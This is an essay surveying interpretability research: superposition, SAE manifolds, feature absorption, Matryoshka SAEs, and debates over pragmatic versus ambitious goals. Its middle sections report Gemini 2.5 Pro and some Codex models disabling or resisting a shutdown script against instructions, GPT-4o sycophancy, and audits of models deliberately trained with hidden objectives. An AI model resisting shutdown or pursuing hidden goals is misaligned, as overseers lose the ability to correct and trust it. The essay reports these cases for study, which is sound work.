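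Even if every neuron had exactly one job, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in all. Each neuron writes a direction into a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Some neurons may write nearly the same thing, so this doesn't prove that the stream holds more features than dimensions, but it leaves plenty of room for the overlaps that Elhage and colleagues described in their toy models. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) say there is ample evidence that networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. Cammarata's evidence from Inception v1 challenges part of that case, but it does not show how a language model organises its residual stream.

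### A circle in seven pieces

An activation in the residual stream can also contain things that are not simply present or absent. In some networks the days of the week lie together in a plane, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* explains, and a rotation turns each day into the next. If day k sits at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

then turning the plane by about 51 degrees moves Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on round to Monday. Two numbers hold the whole week and the order of its days.

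An SAE's L1 penalty favors breaking this circle up. The latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs at least three directions, 120 degrees apart, to reach every point in the plane. A day halfway between two of those directions requires both latents at full strength, which incurs twice the L1 penalty of one latent that points straight at the day. An SAE with a large dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by giving each day its own latent. A researcher who read the seven labels separately would not learn that the network had arranged the days in a cycle, or that it could move between them by rotation, even though every label would be correct and the reconstruction could be perfect.

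Researchers call such a shape a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and use it for any curved shape that takes up only a few dimensions. They describe an activation as a sum of points on a few shapes, rather than the usual sum of a few directions, and treat a single direction as the simplest kind of shape.

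To see what an SAE does with such data, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. When the SAE could use about four latents per activation, it did best at giving each shape a small group of latents that served as its coordinates, which they call compact capture. With fewer active latents, the shapes shattered, with different latents covering different regions. With more, the SAE spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, which they call dilution.

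They then trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. These real dictionaries showed dilution. When the researchers rebuilt each shape by adding its most useful latents one at a time, they needed many more latents than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 post about the same work, shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher could not learn from either that the network places temperatures along a continuous scale.

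Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these shapes. They moved activations gradually from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the region between the two values affects the output. It is weaker evidence for a curve, because we would expect a similar change if each day had its own direction and Wednesday's faded as Thursday's grew.

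The same paper suggests that the shapes explain several known failures of SAEs. Two training runs could divide the same circle at different points and both be right. Steering with one latent could push an activation off the curve, into a region where the model's activations don't normally fall. Automated interpretation could fail because it describes only fragments of a shape. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of concepts with an obvious order, such as colours, dates and temperatures. It is much less clear what curve would explain an unstable latent for a concept without such an order, like legal citations.

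### Grouping latents, or replacing them

If latents are pieces of a shape, it should be possible to reassemble them. One might try grouping those with similar directions, but latents for opposite ends of a temperature scale may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active together. They write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit a model borrowed from the physics of magnets:

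p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, after allowing for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong exclusion can also indicate that latents are related. Latents for Wednesday and Thursday, for example, might almost never be active on the same token because they belong to the same circle.

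When the researchers grouped latents with strong positive or negative connections, they recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without having to specify them. They also found a shape they had not known about, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. This counts in favour of SAEs as tools for discovery, since the latents led the researchers to a structure that no single latent represents. But the grouping is unreliable when a latent belongs to several shapes, and the researchers call it a workaround.

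A dictionary may also waste a large share of its latents on curved shapes. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath examine this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). A feature that is a single direction needs only one latent, but each extra latent assigned to a curved feature reduces the error a little more. A dictionary can therefore keep improving its score by dividing common shapes more finely instead of finding rare features.

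A simple version of their model shows when this happens. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that spending n latents on a feature leaves an error proportional to n^−β. The best way to divide the dictionary gives feature i a number of latents proportional to

i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, this falls so steeply that a few common shapes take up most of the dictionary, and the number of features that get any latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the dictionary size. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 16 times larger has latents for only 8 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation. If they are, the largest dictionaries represent far fewer features than their millions of latents suggest.

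A more direct fix is a block-sparse dictionary, in which each entry is a block of several directions. Training limits the number of active blocks but lets the directions within a block combine freely. A two-dimensional block could hold the whole circle of weekdays, so training would not reward splitting it into seven features. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes results from image models. A rabbit takes up a few dimensions instead of one, with its ears and face in different places. In a clip of a walking wolf, the activation moves within its block as the wolf moves.

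The method keeps most of what defines an SAE. It learns a large dictionary from activations and still relies on sparsity, using a few entries at a time, but it no longer treats a single direction as the basic unit. Someone also has to decide how many dimensions a block should have, and the right number may differ between weekdays and rabbits. Balsam doesn't expect one method to win. He would use something like these blocks for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention, and he considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, which fits what Arora and colleagues found.

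### Describing an activation in sentences

Neurons, latents and blocks all leave a researcher with the job of working out what each part means. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, produce the description directly. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation x and writes a passage of text about it. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training aims to minimise

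‖x − R(V(x))‖²

This is the same objective as the SAE's reconstruction error, with sentences in place of a list of latents. Words can't be adjusted in small continuous steps, so Anthropic trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

Plain-language readouts avoid some of the problems with a dictionary. A phrase such as "a year in the late 1980s" can express a position on a scale without a separate latent for each part of it. A sentence can also show how things are related, whereas a list of active latents for "princess", "crown" and "lost" doesn't show who lost what. Researchers also don't have to choose a dictionary size. But a latent is the same direction every time, so researchers can count how often it is active across millions of tokens or remove it and observe the effect. Readouts are much harder to count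 or compare because each activation gets a new paragraph.

The best evidence that the readouts are useful comes from an auditing test in which AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. The set-up was similar to Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams of people searched a model for a hidden objective. Agents with the readouts still failed in most attempts, but they found the hidden cause 12% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without them. This success rate measures something closer to the practical goal than reconstruction error does.

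The main objection to the readouts is that they sometimes make specific, false claims about the text the model is reading. This is partly because training rewards text that leads to the right activation, whether or not the text is true. If the model is reading about a meeting on Tuesday and the verbaliser writes "a meeting on Monday", the rebuilt activation may be nearly as close as with the correct day, so training does little to correct the mistake. In principle, the two models could also learn to use a word in a private sense that works for reconstruction but misleads human readers.

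Researchers can catch an invented detail about the prompt by reading the prompt. They can't check a readout that way when it describes the model as suspecting a test or wanting to hide something, and auditors care most about those claims. The label on an SAE latent can also be wrong, but the latent stays fixed, so researchers can look for counterexamples. To confirm a sentence about one activation, they need other evidence, such as a probe, a behavioural test or a change to the activation that has the predicted effect.

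Any such readout is also limited because some of what a network computes may have no natural description in words. Work published in July 2026 on verbalizable representations examines which parts of a model's internal state can be put into words. Some parts are surely hard to describe this way. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the weights that direct attention to recent tokens are needed for nearly every prediction, yet a fluent summary of what the model is "thinking" would be unlikely to mention them.

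## The view that the problem should stay fixed while methods change

Anthropic's test of its plain-language readouts would work equally well for other methods. The AI agents could have used an SAE, a set of neuron labels or only conversation with the model, and their success rates could still have been compared. Some researchers think much more of the field should work this way, starting with a question about a model and a test of whether someone has answered it, and treating latents, neurons and weight components as replaceable means of answering it.

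On this view, the questions should last, along with the tests researchers use to measure their progress. It isn't very important whether SAE latents last.

### Decompose, describe, validate

A mild version of this idea has wide support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. If a description fails, they revise either the description or the decomposition. The paper's 29 authors include Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Lucius Bushnaq, who have since pursued quite different methods.

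An SAE belongs to the first step and automated interpretation to the second. Keeping the steps separate makes it easier to replace one without changing the others. For example, a team could switch from latents to neurons and still test whether the new labels predict when each neuron is active.

This view also guards against the common mistake of treating a description as a finding before anyone has tested it. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people interpreted the same directions in the language model BERT very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

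Researchers can validate a description of a network by checking whether it predicts what happens when they remove a part, or whether it explains an unusual failure. In 2020, Cammarata and others tested their account of the curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier by building replacements by hand and putting them into the network. The highest standard in the review is to use an explanation to achieve a practical goal, in fair competition with other methods, on tasks not chosen to favor the researchers' own method.

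However, the three steps define a plan of work more than a problem. Probing doesn't fit the plan, because it starts with a concept and then searches for it in the network, and the review treats probing as a separate approach. Plain-language readouts don't fit it well either, since they describe an activation without first dividing it into parts.

### Stepping-stone goals and proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped the requirement to decompose anything. The team had once hoped to reverse engineer networks completely, but now considers this one bet among several. It thinks most researchers who share its goals would achieve more by working on specific problems in current models.

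Part of the reason is that the team regrets how it measured progress on SAEs, which took up much of its time in 2024. It compared them by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Some new designs improved on this measure, but it was unclear what the improvements meant. An SAE with no reconstruction error would be extremely useful, but when the error falls from, say, 20% to 15%, researchers can't tell from that what they can now do with the SAE. The team believes it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned much more from practical tests, such as whether classifiers built from latents cope better with unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

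The DeepMind team now recommends starting with a stepping-stone goal, called a North Star, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future AI systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so researchers also need a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be scored objectively on a present model. To judge a proxy, they should ask whether success at it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. The team thinks reconstruction error fails this test because the team can't see which goal a lower error would serve.

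A proxy task can still test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives people, they can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and test it. But the prediction should not be only about interpretability concepts. Finding that a latent labelled "deception" affects other latents is weak evidence of understanding, because the label may be wrong. It is much stronger evidence if an intervention changes how often the model lies.

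The other main recommendation is method minimalism, which means trying the simplest methods first. Researchers might spend a few days on prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to something more complicated only if these fail. What counts as simple depends on the circumstances, since researchers who already have trained transcoders can produce an attribution graph with little effort. The team says it would still welcome a highly complex method that verifiably worked on an important task.

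Its investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how far a simple method can go. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it saw a message that requesting the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the researchers had explicitly asked it not to resist. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

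They reached this explanation without examining any activations. It is convincing for Gemini but may not hold for every model. According to the same post, Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Chris Potts had already asked the field to analyse problems that matter, instead of toy problems chosen to show how a method works. His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a latent. Potts would have found their use persuasive evidence for the safety value of interpretability. His conclusion differs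 from the DeepMind team's, because he also wants much deeper theoretical work and less dependence on AI safety as a justification.

### Finding what a model was secretly trained to do

An example shows the advantage of a fixed problem. Suppose a developer secretly trains a language model to recommend a particular airline whenever someone mentions travelling with children. An investigator has a week to examine the model and then submits a sentence saying what the secret training was for. A grader who knows the answer marks the sentence right or wrong. The grader can also check whether the sentence predicts the model's behaviour by testing whether the model recommends the airline to people travelling with children and not to other travellers.

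An investigator with an SAE might run ordinary conversations through the model, look for latents that are active for no obvious reason, and find that a latent for airlines is active on questions about toddlers. Another might decompose the weights and find a component that responds to mentions of children and makes the model more likely to name the airline. A third could train probes for several hundred commercial topics and see which ones respond when nothing in the conversation explains it. A fourth might ask the model thousands of questions and read its answers.

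All four would submit the same sentence, and the grader wouldn't need to know where it came from. By contrast, a probe for airlines has no latents, so asking how much variance it explains with 50 active latents is meaningless.

Repeating the exercise on many models would give a score. If 20 models had different secrets and 10 clean models had none, an investigator who identified eight of the secrets and wrongly reported one in a clean model would have a success rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The clean models are important because someone determined to find a secret can probably find evidence for one in any model.

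The success criterion doesn't favor any method, but the test conditions might. Giving investigators the original model as well would help anyone who compares activations before and after training. The probes work only if the list of topics includes airlines. Researchers have so far decomposed the weights of only fairly small models, so a test on a large commercial model would currently rule that method out. Sharkey and colleagues would like researchers to agree on standard networks to study, as biologists did with fruit flies, so that they can compare results. The DeepMind team is wary of using very small models for this, such as the smallest GPT-2, because they may have quirks that larger ones lack.

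Researchers can also game a fixed task, sometimes unintentionally. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". That detector could score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss every carefully hidden lie.

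Anthropic's auditing game, which resembled the airline example, had a milder version of this problem. The investigators received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents came from the suspicious training. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to a clever text search, and the DeepMind team doubts that this would work in a real case. Researchers could later set the same problem without providing the documents. The stepping-stone goal gives them a reason to change a test that no longer measures what they care about, but they still have to notice when a test has stopped doing so.

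### Tests that outlasted their methods

Earlier work on explaining networks provides some evidence that a question can outlast the methods for answering it. In the 2010s, many researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the classifier's answer. People tended to judge the maps by eye, so if a classifier labeled a picture "bird" and the map highlighted the bird, the explanation seemed right.

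In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a classifier had learned. In one test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a second classifier on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training pictures. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't be explaining what the original classifier learned.

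Some popular methods failed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps regardless of changes to the weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. The plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the classifier's score, gave maps that did change, and it passed both tests.

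A picture with two pixels shows how a map can look right for the wrong reason. Let the classifier's score be

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient is (w₁, w₂), which depends entirely on the weights. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, giving (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the picture is (1, 0), trained weights of (0.8, 0.3) give the map (0.8, 0), and random weights of (−0.5, 0.9) give (−0.5, 0). Both maps highlight only the first pixel because the second is blank, so they look much the same if the sign is ignored. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect in real classifiers, where the shape of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers.

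In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a similar check for probes. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy. The activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns. To help distinguish these, Hewitt and Liang give every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26, which makes the second more informative despite its slightly lower accuracy.

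These checks have stayed in use as models and methods changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in pictures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the weight test on maps from a new kind of image model. Researchers have since run comparable checks on SAEs by training them on language models with random weights.

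The tests themselves have needed revision, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the weight test's result depends on the pictures used. Guided backpropagation passed the test on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. It highlighted the object that the classifier had learned to use, and the maps from a random network looked different. When a picture has only one object, a map that traces its outline may look right for any classifier. So the 2018 test was less decisive than it seemed, but researchers still need to know whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned.

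A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post by Lee Sharkey, complains that mechanistic interpretability keeps repeating failures already known from this older work. The comment is harsh about the field's reading habits, but it supports using fixed tests. If researchers had routinely applied the old checks to each new method, they might have found some of SAEs' weaknesses sooner.

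### What changes with a paradigm

Sharkey uses the field's history to make a different point. He borrows the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Researchers use it to solve problems until they accumulate too many results it can't explain. A crisis follows, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one.

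In Sharkey's account, mechanistic interpretability has gone through two smaller versions of this, which he calls waves. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021 and studied individual neurons, until polysemantic neurons became too hard to ignore. The second began in 2022 with superposition and soon settled on sparse dictionaries. By June 2025, Sharkey thought it was in crisis too. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, couldn't explain why features have the geometry they do, and had several incompatible ways of handling representations that span more than one layer. He regards DeepMind's disappointing SAE results earlier that year as the final problem that brought on the crisis.

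Sharkey suggests that parameter decomposition, his own group's method, could contribute to a third wave, though he stresses that it isn't one yet. Adam Shai questions in a comment how different it would be, replacing parameters with activations in part of Sharkey's argument to make a case for "Activation Decomposition", which Shai obviously does not consider a new paradigm. Sharkey replies that a method designed to solve the second wave's problems is bound to resemble it. He also doubts that deciding whether the field has a paradigm leads to much practical advice.

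Sharkey's history supports the view that methods are replaceable, since the field has already changed its basic unit once and may do so again. But it also creates a difficulty for that view, because standards of success are part of a paradigm and can change with it. In the first wave, it was enough to show that a network contained interpretable structure, because some researchers doubted it. Parameter decomposition also changes the meaning of "feature", which Sharkey defines as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The question "how many features does this layer have?" could therefore have different answers before and after the change, even for the same network. The secret-training question is more likely to survive because it doesn't use any of these terms.

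But a question about behaviour may still be a poor one if researchers lack the right concepts. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* raises this possibility with the example of a microprocessor, a system that engineers understand completely. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard techniques from neuroscience to a simulation of a chip that ran old video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from starting. This correctly identifies the transistors that only Donkey Kong needs, but it is a bad explanation of the chip, because those transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to the game. Researchers who lacked the concept of an adder would not have known to ask whether the transistors were part of one.

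Researchers sometimes discover a concept through the method they are using. The DeepMind team describes a project in which Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models make things up. They found latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about, and others that were active only for unfamiliar ones. Nobody had asked them to look for such a signal, and it would have been hard to set that task first because the hypothesis came from the latents. Once they had the hypothesis, they could test it by steering with the latents. This made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions.

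### How long can research go without a task?

The DeepMind team accepts that some projects should begin with curiosity. It advises researchers to explore for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that could test whether their insight is real. If they can't find one, they can extend the time once, but should then usually move on.

Critics think this is the wrong way to do basic science. One commenter on the post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they expect the field to do too much of it, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. That seems plausible, but the team finds it hard to tell how many people are still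 working on complete reverse engineering, so we don't know how large the imbalance is.

The work of Lindsey's team at Anthropic provides more specific evidence against strict time limits. The DeepMind post opens with that team's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, as its main example of good practice. But that work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project started with a vague question about what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent the character. They devised tasks, such as making the model harder to manipulate, only after that. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way.

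The DeepMind team answers that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. This is a reasonable argument for giving most researchers stricter limits. It also implies that the limits guard against wasted time but aren't necessary for good research, since a two-week deadline could easily have ended the second project.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the more basic objection that tasks tend to displace understanding altogether. Interpretability methods have disadvantages that prompting doesn't, yet they have to compete with it on the same measure. The research that scores well survives, even if other research taught people more about the model. The post therefore recommends committing either to understanding models or to improving task scores.

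This is a danger when the task is, for example, to make a model refuse more harmful requests, because someone can succeed without learning anything about the model. It is less of a danger when the answer has to be an explanation, as in the airline case, but an investigator could still identify the secret without knowing how the network stores it or what determines when the network acts on it.

### Full understanding as the fixed goal

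Some researchers want to keep the problem fixed but think the DeepMind team chose the wrong one. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on scaling SAEs, defends the original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work.

Gao compares the alternatives to two ways of finding a fault in a computer program. A programmer can print a few values, guess what went wrong and try again, or use a debugger to inspect the program's state as it runs. With the debugger, the programmer often finds that several assumptions were wrong, including some they hadn't noticed making. Understanding could be especially useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from present models, and thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely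 to predict when it will fail.

Gao thinks researchers can still get feedback while pursuing such an ambitious goal. To test the description of a feature, they could use it to predict when the feature is active, replace the real values in the model with those predictions, and see whether the model still works. To test a circuit, they could check that it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour with causal scrubbing, a strict method that replaces every activation the explanation treats as irrelevant. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He sees progress as moving to stronger tests over time.

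His main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like "Alice gave a snack to" with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation did not cover the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, because the new circuits come from weight-sparse models rather than ordinary ones.

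Gao is as willing as the DeepMind team to replace methods. He lists circuit tracing, parameter decomposition and several more mathematical theories of learning as promising, but does not claim that any of them has found the right units.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible because a large model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Gao could reply that a person only needs to be able to answer any question about the model, given enough time. The commenter thinks this is impossible too, because being completely sure of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao settles for good but imperfect answers, his goal starts to look like the pragmatic one. Another commenter still sees a practical difference between the two goals. Developers who use an interpretability signal to correct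 a model also give it an incentive to hide whatever the signal detects, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, says that each side gets something important right and misses something. In practice the two sides could support many of the same projects, and they differ more over how much of a network researchers can safely leave unexplained. The DeepMind team thinks networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and is willing to leave most of that tail unexplained. That may be enough to explain why Gemini disabled a shutdown script, but it would not be enough if a model had a dangerous habit that appeared only in rare circumstances and depended on the unexplained part.

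Gao expects that as researchers score better on his tests, they will find flaws in the tests and need new ones. SAE researchers have already had this problem with sparsity, because a dictionary can sometimes use fewer latents by representing the model's features less accurately.

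## How the sparsity objective distorts features

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" as two directions at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 1 when present. Every elephant is an animal, so "elephant" never occurs without "animal". A quarter of inputs mention an elephant and have the activation (1, 1). Another quarter mention some other animal and have (1, 0), and the remaining half mention no animal and have (0, 0).

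An SAE that learned the model's own features would have one latent for each. Both would be active for elephants and only one for other animals, so the average number of active latents would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. Each active latent would have a value of 1, so the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) would also be 0.75.

Now suppose only the elephant latent's direction changes, to (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1 and contains both features equally. At a value of √2, or about 1.41, this latent reconstructs (1, 1) by itself, so the animal latent can stay off for elephants. The average number of active latents falls to 0.50, and the average penalty falls to 0.25 × 1.41 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.60. Both codes reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so the second has the lower loss.

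An SAE's encoder can only take dot products, add offsets and apply ReLU, but that is enough to produce this code:

animal latent = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

elephant latent = ReLU(√2 x₂)

For an elephant these give 0 and √2, for another animal 1 and 0, and for neither 0 and 0.

Researchers call this feature absorption because the elephant latent has absorbed part of the animal latent's role. The animal latent now represents animals other than elephants. Someone who read the passages that activate it would find many kinds of animal and nothing else, and would probably label it "animal". That label would be right whenever the latent was active, but the latent would miss half of all animals.

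Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that partial absorption also lowers the loss. Let δ be the amount of "animal" that the elephant latent carries, from 0 to 1. If every direction has length 1, the average penalty in our example is

0.25 (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + 0.25

The penalty falls continuously from 0.75 to 0.60 as δ rises, so training that began with the correct dictionary would move away from it. (The paper's proof lets the directions grow longer, so there the penalty falls to 0.50.)

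The hierarchy between the two features causes absorption. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four made-up features that occurred independently, it recovered all four. When they let one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared. A looser hierarchy also caused partial absorption. When the narrower feature accompanied the broader one 95% of the time, the broader feature's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both.

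Replacing the L1 penalty with a top-k rule doesn't remove the problem. If only one latent can be active, the true code leaves something out for every elephant, while the absorbed code makes no errors. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with a version of this rule that allowed two latents. Their inputs contained 2.14 features on average, so the SAE could not represent every feature separately. A higher limit would have removed the pressure toward absorption in this toy example, but in a language model a spare latent could nearly always help reconstruct something else.

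The sparsity penalty can also reward combining features that have no hierarchical relationship. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle". For a red triangle, separate "red" and "triangle" latents incur a penalty of 2, while a combined latent incurs 1.41. A large dictionary has room for many such combinations, even if the model handles colour and shape independently.

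### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a task where they knew the right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained linear probes to read the letter from the model's activations, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

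In one dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe for words beginning with S classified it correctly. Latent 1085 was active instead, as it was on other forms of "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe direction as latent 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

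Setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much less likely to answer "S". Repeating the test with the S direction removed from latent 1085 had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model was using "starts with S" on this word even though the latent with that label was off.

The model reads a word's first letter from a direction that many words share, but the SAE treats some of those words as exceptions, so the SAE's features are not the units the model uses. The SAE can still reasonably be defended as a compression method, since its code arguably loses no information. Anyone who knows that "short" begins with S can work out what latent 1085 implies.

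Chanin and colleagues measured an absorption rate, which is the number of clear cases of absorption divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. A case counted only if all the main latents for the letter were off and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. This criterion excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so the true rate is probably higher. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

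Absorption appeared in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of open ones and some they had trained on models from two other families. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied widely between letters. Absorption also seems to affect interventions. When the researchers used latents to replace one letter with another, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, and it worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

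### Nested dictionaries

The most prominent repair is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It is a set of dictionaries inside one another, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on up to the full list. Each has to rebuild the activation without the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, training minimises the sum of

‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

over all the chosen sizes m, with some limit on the number of active latents.

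In the elephant example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If that latent stays on for elephants, the dictionary misses only the "elephant" part, and its average squared error is 0.25. If absorption turns the latent off, the dictionary misses everything about elephants, and the error doubles to 0.50. Unless the sparsity penalty is weighted very heavily, the added error outweighs the reduction in that penalty.

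On artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE absorbed broad features into narrower ones, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the broad features almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates and less overlap between latents' directions, which suggests that fewer latents combined separate concepts, as in "red triangle". Ordinary SAEs often did worse on practical tasks as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs usually held steady or improved. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train.

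The result is impressive for a simple change, and Bussmann and colleagues reasonably take it as a sign that other faults in SAEs may be easier to fix than people thought. But there is another drawback that reconstruction error does not reveal.

### Dictionaries that are too small

In the smallest dictionary, pointing the single latent straight at "animal" gives an average squared error of 0.25. The best direction is about (0.85, 0.53), which mixes in a good deal of "elephant" and cuts the error to about 0.10. The mixed latent overstates "elephant" a little for other animals, but its error for elephants is much smaller than that of the pure "animal" latent.

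Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this problem hedging. It occurs when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features and the features are correlated. The latent for one feature then picks up some of any feature that tends to occur with it, and a negative amount of any feature that tends to exclude it. Squared error causes this, not the sparsity penalty. PCA has no sparsity penalty, yet without subtracting the average first it would give the same mixed direction in our example. A strong L1 penalty can even prevent hedging between loosely correlated features, though it doesn't help with strict hierarchies or with features that exclude each other.

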